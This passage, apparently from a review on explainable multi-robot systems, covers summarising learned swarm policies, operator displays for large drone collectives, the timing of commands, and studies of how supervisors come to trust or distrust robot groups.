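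For the shape-filling robots, the map instead plots the output of the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and helps to train the controller. Its estimates were high in the empty centre of a star or a letter B. This is good evidence of what the robots learned to seek, but it does not directly show what they would do, because the critic does not steer them.

The other robots can't detect the virtual robot, so the map also leaves out how they would react to it. The map shows one robot's response at a single moment, so it could miss the cause of a group's behaviour if that behaviour depended mainly on robots reacting to each other's reactions, as in a livelock.

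### Summarising what learned robots do

An operator may care more about which robots do which jobs, and in what order, than about why one robot turned left. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) simulated trained robots and recorded which tasks the robots had detected or completed at each stage. For three robots on a small rescue mission, the resulting model had 63 states and 577 transitions, far too many for a person to read.

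The researchers therefore took the most probable route through the model and kept only the moments when robots finished a task. The resulting chart has a row for each robot and a column for each stage. In the example, a drone and a ground robot first rescue a victim together, then two ground robots remove an obstacle, and finally the drone fights a fire.

They tested these charts on 116 people, who also watched animations of the same kind of mission. On average, people answered 1.8 of two questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. The researchers also wrote a program that answers questions such as "when does the drone rescue the victim?" in words. People got 5.2 of six questions right with its answers, compared with 2.3 with those from an earlier method adapted from single robots.

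Much of the improvement came from leaving out irrelevant details. For example, the earlier method might report that the drone rescues the victim when a ground robot has not detected the fire. The new method uses only the robots and conditions that people have marked in advance as relevant to the task. This makes the answers clearer, but it could hide a fault. If the robots had learned to abandon victims whenever they detected a fire, and fire had not been marked as relevant, the explanation would not mention it.

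### When nobody knows the order of events

The 2022 method assumes that somebody can observe all the robots at once. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) drops that assumption. Each robot records only its own tasks, and there is no shared clock. The program puts one task before another only if some robot's record, or a chain of records, shows that order.

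Suppose robot 1 completes task A and then helps robot 2 with task C, while robot 3 completes task B alone. A must have come before C, because robot 1 did both. The records don't show whether B came before or after C. If a user asked when the robots do C, the program's answer would be that A must be completed first and that B *may* need to be.

This is an honest way to handle missing information, but "must" is stronger than the evidence, which shows only that A came first in the runs the program examined. The robots might always do A first even though they could do C without it. Preventing them from doing A would show whether they can still do C.

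In a study of 20 people, those using summaries of this kind got 4.25 out of six questions right, against 3.1 with separate charts for each robot. In a second study, 21 people received answers in words and did significantly better on all three types of question than with a method that treated each robot separately. The scenarios were small, with four robots and four tasks in the second study.

Larger groups were harder to summarise. With nine robots and seven tasks, 100 simulated missions produced 100 different diagrams, so none was typical, although many had a similar structure. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program's answer to one question listed 153 conditions that might matter and none that definitely did. Such an answer may be accurate, but an operator could not do much with it.

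### Recovering a controller from video

Sometimes investigators have no access to the robots' software and can only watch the robots move. In *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022) tried to recover a readable controller from the movements of 20 simulated robots. Each controller is a behaviour tree, here a list of three actions that every robot carries out in order. The actions are chosen from nine options, such as moving towards neighbours, moving away from them or heading south-east.

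The program describes the group's movement with eight information markers, including the position of its centre, the distance between neighbours and how far the robots travel. It then generates controllers, simulates each one and compares its markers with the original's. It keeps the closest matches, mixes and alters them, and repeats this for 30 generations.

Of 100 randomly chosen controllers, the program recovered 75 exactly. It got another 18 at least half right by the researchers' measure of similarity, and the other seven scored lower. This is promising, but the task was fairly easy. Three actions chosen from nine give at most 729 ordered combinations, so a computer could have tried them all. The nine options also always included the right actions, whereas a real swarm might follow a rule that nobody had thought to include.

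Some of the controllers that the program got wrong still produced similar behaviour, just as several mechanisms could produce identical tracks in the case of the ring. A recovered controller is therefore a hypothesis about the swarm. It becomes more convincing if it also matches the swarm's behaviour in conditions that were not in the video.

### Does the explanation predict a new case?

An explanation can be clear and convincing without being true. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the behaviour. A good test is to use the explanation to predict what the group will do in a new situation, and then check whether the prediction was right.

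The geometric explanation of the ring predicts the limit on the number of robots fairly well. Its prediction matched Vega and colleagues' simulation for a 12-degree field of view and was one too high for their real robots with a 50-degree view. The explanation that "each robot turns left when it detects another" is true, but it gives no limit until somebody works out how the turns combine.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people predict an agent's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes such an experiment with a single simulated agent. People watched videos of the agent, then predicted how well it would do when it started in a different room. The researchers expected videos from varied starting points to help more than videos from the usual starting point, which would show nothing about the new room.

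Boggess and colleagues used a similar test for groups. In their "why not" questions, people read why the robots had failed to do a task on one map and then predicted what would happen on another. Testing people's predictions is much better than asking whether they like an explanation. In the 2022 study, people got only half as many answers right with the animations as with the charts, yet their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on six of seven measures, including understanding and trust.

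However, a wrong prediction in these studies could mean either that the explanation was false or that the person misread it. Because the program turns logical formulas into sentences, another program could apply the formulas to thousands of new runs and count the errors. If the formulas were right 99% of the time but people only 60%, the wording would need work. Better wording would only make people more likely to believe a false explanation if the formulas often failed.

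The new cases should also include changes that matter for groups, such as more robots, a narrower door or a robot that stops. An explanation that works for four robots may fail for 40, and the user studies did not test this. The response map for the prey has better support on this point, because the researchers report that changing the number of animals and their speeds did not stop the prey from gathering at the boundary. That evidence comes from simulation, so the reality gap still applies.

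### What if nobody can act on the explanation?

Even a faithful explanation may achieve little. Longo warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a screen shows reasons and confidence scores but nobody has a real chance to check, challenge or correct the decision. The system then meets a formal requirement for explanation without giving anyone more control.

When drones help decide which injured people to rescue first, explaining their ranking helps the injured only if the operator can act on the explanation. Longo cites a study in which a drone failed to measure heart rates in a third of recordings. Suppose a drone gives someone a low priority because it could not get a reading, and the operator's screen explains this. The explanation could save that person's life if the operator can change the ranking or send a medic. If the operator can only click "acknowledge", it does not help the injured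 person, and the operator may later be blamed for having read it.

According to research that Longo reviews, a person overseeing such a system needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Of these, an explanation supplies only the information. Longo also argues that people the system classifies should be able to challenge it, perhaps through intermediaries, because someone lying injured cannot complain about a drone.

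A good reply to this objection is that explanations have other users. The experts whom Brandao and colleagues consulted expected developers to use explanations to find bugs, and warehouse designers to use them to improve layouts. After an accident, investigators can use them to distinguish a software failure from a mistake in procedure, if the event logs are good enough. In San Francisco, understanding why requests for confirmation had piled up led Waymo to change the rule that caused them, although the change came too late to help people stuck behind stalled cars that night.

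The reply answers only part of the objection. Explanations help developers and investigators because these people can change the system or recommend changes. A firefighter stuck behind a stalled robotaxi needs a way to move the car much more than an explanation of why it stopped. It therefore seems sensible to decide what each person will be able to do before deciding what to explain to them. This is hardest when the robots have different owners. Even if investigators found out exactly why the cars in Austin blocked one another, each company could change only its own cars.

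## Showing a large group to one operator

An operator has to find an explanation among everything else on the screen before acting on it. Extra information can make this harder, because people can attend to only a few things at once. The important fact may also be a relation between robots, such as two of them waiting for each other, which neither robot's status shows. A group of 200 robots has 19,900 pairs, too many for an operator to check one by one.

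Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people keep track of individual drones. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours, then reported the colour of a drone that had vanished partway through. Accuracy dropped when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before. When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to report a higher workload than when it stayed the same, as if the effort of tracking the larger group had carried over. These differences were modest, and software could often detect a missing drone, which would leave the operator free to deal with questions about the group.

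### Every drone or one symbol

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of showing 800 simulated drones to one operator. The drones formed four groups of 200, called collectives. Each collective looked for a new base much as honeybees look for a nest. Its drones inspected possible sites, then flew back to recruit others to the ones they favoured. The operator could add ten drones to a site's supporters, tell a collective to abandon a site, or order it to move to a site once 30% of its drones supported that site. The aim was for each collective to move twice, each time to the most valuable site within range.

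One display showed every drone, coloured by what it was doing. The other showed each collective as a rectangle divided into quarters for drones that were uncommitted, favouring a site, committed to a site or moving. Each quarter grew brighter as more drones were in that state. Operators could open windows with exact numbers on both displays. The analysis covered 28 people per display, who answered 12 questions about the situation while they worked, such as which collectives were investigating a particular site.

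| Measure | Every drone drawn | One symbol per collective |
|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Best site chosen, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Questions answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 62 | 57 |

Decisions were hard when the best sites were far from the collective's base. Roundtree and colleagues reported significance tests but no standard effect sizes, though some can be calculated from their figures. The gap in correct answers is very large, about 1.6 standard deviations. If one operator were picked at random from each group, the one with the symbols would have the better score about 90% of the time. The gain in speed is small, about 0.2 standard deviations or 21 seconds. Wrong choices fell from 84 to 39 out of 336.

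The simulated collectives chose the best site about 74% of the time without an operator. People who saw every drone decided faster than the collectives did alone, but they chose the best site hardly any more often.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. The two groups of people came from different universities, so they may have differed in ways unrelated to the display. Some of those with the symbols had also practised on an extra algorithm beforehand. And 16 of the 24 questions in the study's pool depended on numbers in the pop-up windows, which people with the symbols tended to keep open, so part of their advantage may have come from those numbers rather than the symbols.

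The symbols also had drawbacks. People who used them rated the task as more mentally demanding (23.6 compared with 19.3 on that part of the workload scale). They also told collectives to abandon the best site more often, though this difference was not statistically significant. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that watching the drones stream towards a site may have helped the other group understand what a collective was doing.

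### No combination was best throughout

The drones' algorithm also affects how much the operator has to do. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared both displays under two algorithms, with the same 56 people. Under the first, the drones reached agreement by themselves, and the operator could step in. Under the second, the drones found and assessed sites, but the operator had to build up support for one site and make the final choice.

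| Display | Who builds agreement | Best site chosen | Minutes per decision | Forecasting questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone | Drones | 75.0% | 4.3 | 65% |
| Every drone | Operator | 75.3% | 5.7 | 52% |
| Symbols | Drones | 88.4% | 4.0 | 90% |
| Symbols | Operator | 92.9% | 5.3 | 77% |

The forecasting questions were about what would happen next, such as whether support for a site would fall. The symbols did better on all three measures whichever algorithm the drones used. The best algorithm to pair with the symbols depends on the job. Leaving agreement to the drones saved about 80 seconds per decision and made the collectives easier to predict, while involving the operator produced more correct choices. Practice may explain some of the gain in correct choices, because everyone used the operator-led algorithm last.

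Roundtree and colleagues had expected the best display and the best algorithm from their earlier work to make the best system when combined. They concluded that designers have to test the parts together, which seems right given these results.

### When a summary hides too much

Abstract displays do not suit every task. Roundtree and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people guided a swarm to some places and away from others, with or without obstacles. They did worse with abstract displays than with displays of the individual robots. A likely reason is that steering depends on the robots at the edge, and an outline of the group can overlap an obstacle even if every robot will clear it.

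A summary can be enough for an operator to predict where the whole group will go. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) showed people swarms performing three behaviours and asked them to predict what would come next. People predicted as accurately from an average position with an ellipse round the group as they did from a display of every robot. They predicted less accurately when they saw only a few "leader" robots.

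An ellipse drawn round the group is misleading if the group splits. Suppose 20 robots stop at one end of a yard and 20 at the other, 30 metres apart. Their average position is 15 metres from the nearest robot, and an ellipse round all 40 covers mostly empty ground. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports an experiment in which commands to the whole group lowered workload compared with direct remote control. But swarms with weak attraction between robots split up, and participants wanted to be able to override the group commands when this happened. Hunt and colleagues also note that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults.

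### When explanations compete for attention

Explanations can overload an operator, just as robots on a map can. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang designed a screen for supervising search drones that change their own flight plans (*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 2021). In their initial design, each change opened a box that gave the action, the reason, and the new speed and height. Of the 26 students who watched recordings of it, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

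The redesigned screen showed a short message next to the drone, naming an event and the action paired with it, such as mist and flying lower and slower. The detailed box, which now included pictures from the drone's camera, appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level. The researchers tested the new design on 78 crowd workers, who each watched one recording of about 90 seconds, and on seven people with drone experience, who watched all five recordings.

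In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist while another reported a person. Among the crowd workers, 64% understood both events when the messages were short, compared with 48% when the detailed boxes were open. This is only weak evidence for shorter explanations, because 78 people were divided among five recordings, so the 16-point gap amounts to a few people and could be due to chance. Participants' comments are more persuasive, since both crowd workers and experts complained that too much was happening too fast.

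Neither kind of explanation reliably helped people catch a drone's mistake. When a drone wrongly reported a person, crowd workers got 23% of the mission's status right on average, compared with 62.5% when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed the person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people too ready to accept the drones' decisions. However, every recording included some explanation, so the study did not test whether people would notice more mistakes without one.

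### Filtering explanations

A filter between the robots and the screen can select the explanations the operator needs to see. The drone study's filter used only confidence, which fails when a robot is confident but wrong. In the recording with short messages, the drone reported mist that did not exist, but its confidence was high enough to keep the detailed box closed, so the filter left out evidence that might have exposed the error.

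Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend also considering how much harm a wrong decision could do. One simple way to combine the two is to multiply them:

priority = chance that the decision is wrong × cost if it is wrong

In an invented example, one drone has a 40% chance of being wrong about mist, an error with a severity of 1, and another has a 10% chance of being wrong about a missing person, an error with a severity of 20. A filter based on confidence would put the mist first. The formula gives the mist a priority of 0.4 and the person a priority of 2, so the operator would see the evidence about the person first. The result still depends on the drones' own estimates, but a high severity can keep a decision near the top even when a drone is overconfident.

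The filter also needs a limit. Participants could correctly report about four details on average, however many events there were, so the researchers suggest showing no more than four critical pieces of information. Four is a reasonable starting point, but people who could interact with the screen might manage a different number. Merging messages would also help in a large group. If 40 drones slow down because of the same rain, the operator needs one message with a count, and can open a list of the affected drones. Explanations hidden from the operator should stay in the log for investigators.

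### Waiting before the next command

An operator with a clear display may be tempted to correct a swarm too soon. Robots that respond to their neighbours need time to settle after a command, and a new command before then can disturb them again. Researchers call the benefit of leaving them alone "neglect benevolence".

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people directed 40 simulated robots around a 100 by 100 metre area to find targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once, so operators had reason to keep the group together. Whenever the operator sent a new direction, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. Every two seconds, the robots corrected these errors by averaging their headings with those of neighbours within four metres.

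Suppose two neighbouring robots head 40 degrees apart after a command, and each two-second round of averaging halves the difference. It falls to 10 degrees after four seconds, but an operator who sends a new direction every four seconds could keep returning it to 40. At 0.5 metres per second, two robots that start side by side and drive 40 degrees apart separate by about 34 centimetres every second. Once they are more than four metres apart, they can no longer correct each other directly.

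The experimenters found some evidence of this effect when they delayed communication. People sent 27.8 directions on average with no delay, but with a delay of ten seconds each way, they waited to see the results and sent only 17.8. Waiting longer also kept the swarm better connected, with a score of 0.111 instead of 0.084 on a measure of how well the robots' links held the group together. But people found fewer targets with the delay.

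Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, provide firmer support. They proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of systems with linear equations of motion, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to send a command. If the aim is to reach a new goal as soon as possible, the quantity to minimise is:

T(w) = w + S(w)

Here w is how long the operator waits, and S(w) is how long the swarm then takes to reach the new goal. For example, a swarm that is changing shape might need 30 seconds if it got the command now, but only 12 if it got it ten seconds later, because its current movement brings it closer to the new shape. Waiting would cut the total time, w + S(w), from 30 seconds to 22.

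Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that participants could learn to approximate the best time to give the robots input, and that displays showing how much the robots agreed could improve the participants' performance.

Waiting helps only if the group is moving towards a useful state. Robots in a deadlock will not recover on their own, so a display should show whether disagreement among the robots is falling. Emergency stops should never depend on the group settling first, because a robot heading for a person has to stop at once.

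### Seeing 20 seconds ahead

In the experiment with delays, the operator saw where the robots had been 10 seconds earlier, and each command took another 10 seconds to reach them, so its effect appeared on the screen 20 seconds after the operator sent it. In a third version of the task, Walker and colleagues kept the delay but added a pale shadow showing where each robot would be 20 seconds after its displayed position, or at the moment it would receive the next command if that came sooner.

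| Condition | Targets found | Coverage of target-rich areas |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 1.47 m² per second |
| Delay | 16.7 | 0.98 m² per second |
| Delay with forecast | 18.9 | 1.24 m² per second |

The forecast offset about two-thirds of the loss in targets and half the loss in coverage. Results with the forecast did not differ significantly from those with no delay, but the study had only 21 people and could have missed a real difference.

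The program made its forecast by assuming that every robot would keep its current speed and heading. This suits a flock moving in one direction but not robots that turn. For the six robots driving round a ring with a radius of one metre at 0.25 metres per second, it would place each robot about five metres from the centre after 20 seconds, instead of one metre. A forecast for such a group has to simulate how the robots react to one another. Running the simulation several times with slightly different starting positions would also show the operator how uncertain the forecast is.

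### The pattern people perceive

People can misread a group even when they see every robot and the information is up to date. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues, 2026) defines the perceptual gap as the difference between how a swarm is organised and how an observer thinks it is organised. The researchers studied this gap in public performances with three swarms, one of tabletop robots, one of small flying robots and one of roughly person-sized wheeled robots. All three ran the same code for behaviours such as "pursuit", in which the robots follow one another round a circle.

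The tabletop robots completed a circle in about eight seconds, while the flying robots, running the same code, took about 100. Someone who watched for ten seconds would see more than a full lap on the table but only a tenth of a lap in the air, and could easily mistake the flying robots' circle for a drift to one side. An operator's screen could prevent this mistake by drawing each robot's recent path or replaying the last two minutes at high speed.

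In another behaviour, "fireworks", the robots repeatedly spread out and came back together. One cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots and 26.9 seconds on the flying ones. The code made the robots change direction after a fixed number of control steps, and the large robots ran those steps about 3.6 times as fast. This difference in timing is part of the reality gap, because it arose before anyone interpreted the movement.

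Audiences also attached different meanings to the swarms, although the code the swarms shared had no instructions to cooperate or dominate. In questionnaires from 54 people, the tabletop robots seemed friendlier and less hostile than the others, and people found it easier to see meaning in their movements. Many compared them to insects or cells and described cooperation. The large robots reminded people of dancers and swans, but also of aggressive machines taking control of territory.

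The swarms also differed in size, sound, costume and staging, so these results do not show which cues caused the different impressions. The questionnaire did not ask people to identify the pattern, so it does not measure how often they misidentified it. *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* directly tests whether people recognise robots gathering, flocking or dispersing amid background noise.

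Software can miss a pattern as well. Imran and colleagues found that two standard markers, for shared direction and for rotation, could not distinguish the fireworks pattern from chance. They did detect it with a marker that compares movement towards and away from the centre with movement around it. A group summary based only on the standard markers could have labelled an orderly swarm as disorganised.

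### Choosing a display for the task

The evidence supports different displays for different tasks:

| Operator's task | Most suitable display |
|---|---|
| Choosing between options for a whole group | A group summary, with exact numbers on request |
| Steering near obstacles, or finding a faulty robot | Individual robots |
| Sending commands over a slow link | A forecast of positions, with a sign of whether the group has settled |
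| Checking a robot's decision | A short explanation, with the evidence and a marker for uncertainty |

An operator may do all four tasks in an hour, so the screen has to make it easy to switch between them. A sensible default is to show the group summary and add individual robots when the group splits, a robot stops reporting or the operator asks for them. The experiments tested these displays separately, so a screen that combines them would need its own trial.

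The uncertainty marker has the least direct evidence behind it, but its use for positions is straightforward. If a robot can travel at up to 0.5 metres per second and last reported ten seconds ago, it could be anywhere within five metres of that point. A circle with that radius shows this uncertainty, which a dot would hide, and it should keep growing until the robot reports again.

Commands need a similar marker. In Roundtree and colleagues' experiment, a few drones sometimes got lost when their collective moved and never received an order to abandon a site. The screen still counted them as supporters of the site, which may have led some operators to repeat the order needlessly. Roundtree and colleagues suggest showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the order. That would match what operators expect, but it would hide the lost drones. A label such as "abandoned, three drones not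 yet informed" would confirm the order and show that three drones were missing.

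## How people come to trust a robot group too much or too little

An operator who can see clearly what a robot group is doing still has to decide how far to rely on it. A warehouse supervisor might trust robot 7 to stop for people, trust the whole fleet to finish the day's orders, and doubt that it could do so with one aisle closed. All three judgements can be right, and each needs its own evidence. A few tests on an empty floor may be enough to check robot 7's brakes, but they don't show how the fleet would cope with a closed aisle.

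Past success is weak evidence that a robot group will keep working well once the number of robots, their surroundings or their software has changed. But a supervisor who has had 200 shifts without problems will probably feel as confident after such a change as before it.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do. A change in one does not necessarily mean a change in the other.

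### Trust based on reliability or on transparency

An operator may trust a swarm because it has usually been right, or because the operator can see how it reaches its decisions. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, studied both kinds of trust in 32 people who worked with a swarm at different levels of reliability and transparency. Both kinds were associated with greater reliance on the swarm and faster responses. But people with more reliability-based trust made fewer correct rejections, while people with more transparency-based trust made more.

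A correct rejection means turning down a recommendation that is wrong. Suppose a swarm makes 200 recommendations and is right 95% of the time, so ten are wrong. An operator who accepts everything makes ten mistakes. A second operator correctly rejects eight of the wrong recommendations but also rejects eight good ones, which also makes ten mistakes. Both operators are right 95% of the time. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the first operator's mistakes do 100 units of harm and the second's do 28.

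Hussein and colleagues found only a correlation between the kind of trust and correct rejections. Transparency may both help people notice errors and make them trust the swarm more, without the trust itself improving their decisions. Either way, the finding supports the researchers' advice that transparency is necessary when people take part in decisions, especially if the swarm is highly reliable. Operators of a reliable swarm see few errors and get little practice at finding them.

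A companion experiment gives firmer evidence about reliability because the researchers varied it themselves. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) reports on 32 people who supervised a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the good ones but rejected fewer of the bad ones. Statistical analysis suggested that reliability affected reliance partly through trust. However, the researchers did not set people's trust directly, so something else that grows with reliability, such as a habit of clicking "accept", could explain part of the link.

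People can catch a smaller share of a swarm's errors and still miss fewer of them, if the swarm makes fewer errors to begin with. If people catch half the errors of a swarm that is right 95% of the time, they miss five errors in 200 recommendations. If they catch 80% of the errors of a swarm that is right only 70% of the time, they miss 12. The more reliable swarm is therefore safer, unless its errors are much more serious.

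### Does one faulty robot lower trust in the rest?

People who supervise several machines may judge each one separately, which researchers call component-specific trust, or let one machine's errors affect their trust in all of them, which is called system-wide trust. When an unreliable machine lowers trust in reliable ones, the result is known as the pull-down effect, or contagion. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper trace the research to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, in which errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in reliable aids.

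The way a system presents itself can affect whether one component's failure changes people's trust in the others. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had people use simulated smart-home systems in which one component became less reliable. Trust in all the components changed when they shared one voice, but fell only in the failing component when there were four voices. The number of voices did not affect how people relied on the systems.

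Giving each robot in a fleet its own name and service record might help a supervisor avoid blaming the whole fleet for one robot's worn wheel. It would be less useful for a jam caused by the robots' interactions, because every robot could have a good record.

### Swarms with broken members

In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) tested online how people respond when some of a swarm's robots have stopped working properly. The more degraded robots a swarm had, the less willing people said they were to rely on it, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets the swarm found. People also rated the more degraded swarms as less cohesive and worse at avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring efficiently.

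Controlling for performance matters because a swarm with more broken robots can still get better results. In an earlier experiment, the swarms with the most degraded members happened to collect the most targets, yet people were least willing to rely on them in future.

Capiola and colleagues interpret their results as support for system-wide trust, but people rated the swarm as a whole, so the results do not show whether they trusted its healthy robots less. The participants' caution may also have been partly justified. If a swarm finds as many targets as before after half its robots have failed, it still has fewer robots left to compensate for the next failure, which is a good reason to be more careful about relying on it in a longer mission.

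These were also statements about what people intended to do. *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, by Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, also measured behaviour. Its 23 participants each supervised six simulated swarms of 256 robots and earned ten cents for every target found. After one minute, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed. Participants could then change the swarm's direction once, and the researchers treated a longer wait before doing so as a sign of greater reliance.

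People waited 33 seconds on average when 5% of the robots had failed and 14 seconds when half had, but the times varied so much that the effect of degradation was not significant. Degradation did not significantly affect trust as measured by questionnaire either. The pandemic cut the study short, and Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small to detect modest effects.

People's trust ratings were almost unrelated to how long they waited before turning the swarm, with a correlation of −0.01. This may be because waiting is a poor measure of reliance. People may turn a swarm quickly even though they trust it, because there are more targets in another direction, or wait despite doubting it, because they don't know what else to do.

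### Fighter pilots and a lagging drone

Experienced operators may be better at judging how far to trust each robot separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. One drone made an error in four of the missions, and all the drones worked properly in the other two.

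The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly when another drone was unreliable. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no clear effect. But the unreliable drone increased the pilots' mental workload.

This is encouraging, but 13 people are too few to rule out a small pull-down effect. The experiment also had no group of beginners, so it cannot show that the pilots' experience protected them. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study with different people and in other settings.

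It was also unusually easy to tell which drone had made the error. According to Mator and Piper, who described the experiment while it was still under way, the drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If a pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out. A pilot who knows which drone failed has a much easier task than an operator looking at a jam among 40 robots.

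The researchers also measured reliance, by having each pilot choose one drone to attack a ground target at the end of each mission. This is closer to a real decision than a questionnaire is, but each choice provides little information, because a pilot choosing at random would avoid the faulty drone three times out of four.

### When one failure should lower trust in all

The pull-down effect is sometimes the right response. If a robot drives through a glass door because its software failed to detect the glass, every robot with the same software may do the same. The supervisor has little reason to doubt the other robots if one stops because of a punctured tyre.

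If a supervisor judges that there is a 30% chance that a robot's failure came from the shared software, the chance that any other robot in the fleet has the same fault is also about 30%, however well that robot has worked until now. It makes sense to stop the whole fleet from using glass doors, but not to give up on the fleet permanently.

Testing can settle the question fairly quickly. Suppose a robot with the software fault would fail at a glass door 80% of the time. If a second robot passes one controlled test, the chance of a shared fault falls from 30% to about 8%, and if it passes another, to under 2%. These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble the original incident, so a pass in bright light is weak evidence if the first robot failed at dusk.

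Trust in the group should also fall when one robot's failure hinders the others, even if the others are undamaged. A robot with dead motors can hold back a whole swarm by continuing to signal to its neighbours. A supervisor could reasonably trust every other robot to work properly and still not expect the swarm to arrive on time.

The opposite mistake, judging every robot separately, may be harder to notice. Operators can miss a common cause because each failure looks minor. If six robots in a fleet of 100 each get stuck once in a week, the six reports may lead to six separate repairs. But if all six stopped at the same door after the same update, that would be a reason to doubt the fleet.

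### People respond differently to the same robots

Average levels of trust can hide opposite reactions among individuals. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chung and Yang on how people judge one automated teammate in the presence of another. Some people's trust in one teammate spilled over to the other, some people showed a contrast effect, in which their judgements of the two moved apart, and some showed no bias. Spill-over was more common than contrast.

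A fleet manager therefore cannot assume that every operator needs the same warning. Telling operators that one robot's fault does not affect the rest could help someone who loses trust in the other robots when one fails, but it might make someone who trusts the others more by comparison too confident in them.

People also differ in how quickly their trust changes. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, recruited 51 people to supervise a simulated ring of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisors could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. As they worked, they reported whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The researchers then fitted a simple equation to each person's reports:

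T(next) = A × T(now) + B × P + G

T is trust, and P is how well the robots have done recently compared with their longer-term record. A, B and G are numbers fitted to the person's reports, with one set used when P is negative and another used otherwise. The closer A is to 1, the more slowly trust moves towards a new level.

Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their values of A. About 59% were "ambivalent", with trust that moved at similar speeds whether the robots were doing well or badly. Another 33% were "pessimistic", and their trust moved roughly four times as fast when the robots were doing badly (A = 0.988) as when they were doing well (A = 0.997). The remaining 8% were "optimistic", and their trust moved faster when the robots were doing well.

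The labels are only a rough guide. The optimistic group was probably just four people. In the pessimistic group's equation, B is negative, so better recent results push trust down slightly, which is hard to explain. The study is better evidence that people's trust changes at different speeds than that there are exactly three kinds of supervisor.

### Trust that rises without better results

People can also come to trust a swarm more without getting better results from it. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023), 120 people used a simulated drone swarm to search a park for casualties. The drones sent back low-resolution pictures, and people decided whether each one showed a casualty. In half the conditions, they could also send a drone back for a sharper picture, but had to wait for it to return.

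People with the option of getting sharper pictures reported more trust in the swarm and a higher workload, but they did not correctly identify significantly more casualties. Waiting for the pictures may have taken time away from other targets. Their greater trust may have been reasonable, since they could check what the drones had found. But an organisation that judged the feature by the trust questionnaire would have overestimated how much it helped.

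The way robots move seems to have less effect on trust. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) reports 20 trials in which people new to swarms used an automated cloakroom whose robots moved either in a grid-like pattern or in a looser, adaptive way. The style of movement affected how predictable the swarm seemed, but trust depended mainly on performance and reliability. That is how trust should work, but 20 trials could easily miss a small effect of movement. The study also did not directly compare good and bad swarms, because performance was meant to be the same in both conditions.

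*Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) found that people's preferences between robot teams depended more on how warm and competent the robots seemed than on how well they did the task. Preference is different from trust and reliance, so this does not show that people would follow a friendly swarm's bad advice. It does suggest that a company choosing between two fleets should look at their delivery records as well as which one its staff like working with.

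### A robot that explains its detour

Unexpected behaviour can reduce trust even if nothing has gone wrong. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied this by having 82 people each follow a four-legged robot through a simulated military mission. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. In the main mission, it left the planned route and headed for the riverbed. The robot gave half the people regular spoken updates and explained that the river had dried up, making another route faster, but said nothing to the rest.

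People rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Ratings fell after the silent detour but stayed stable after the explained one, leaving a gap of 1.2 points between the groups. The explanation did not increase people's reported workload.

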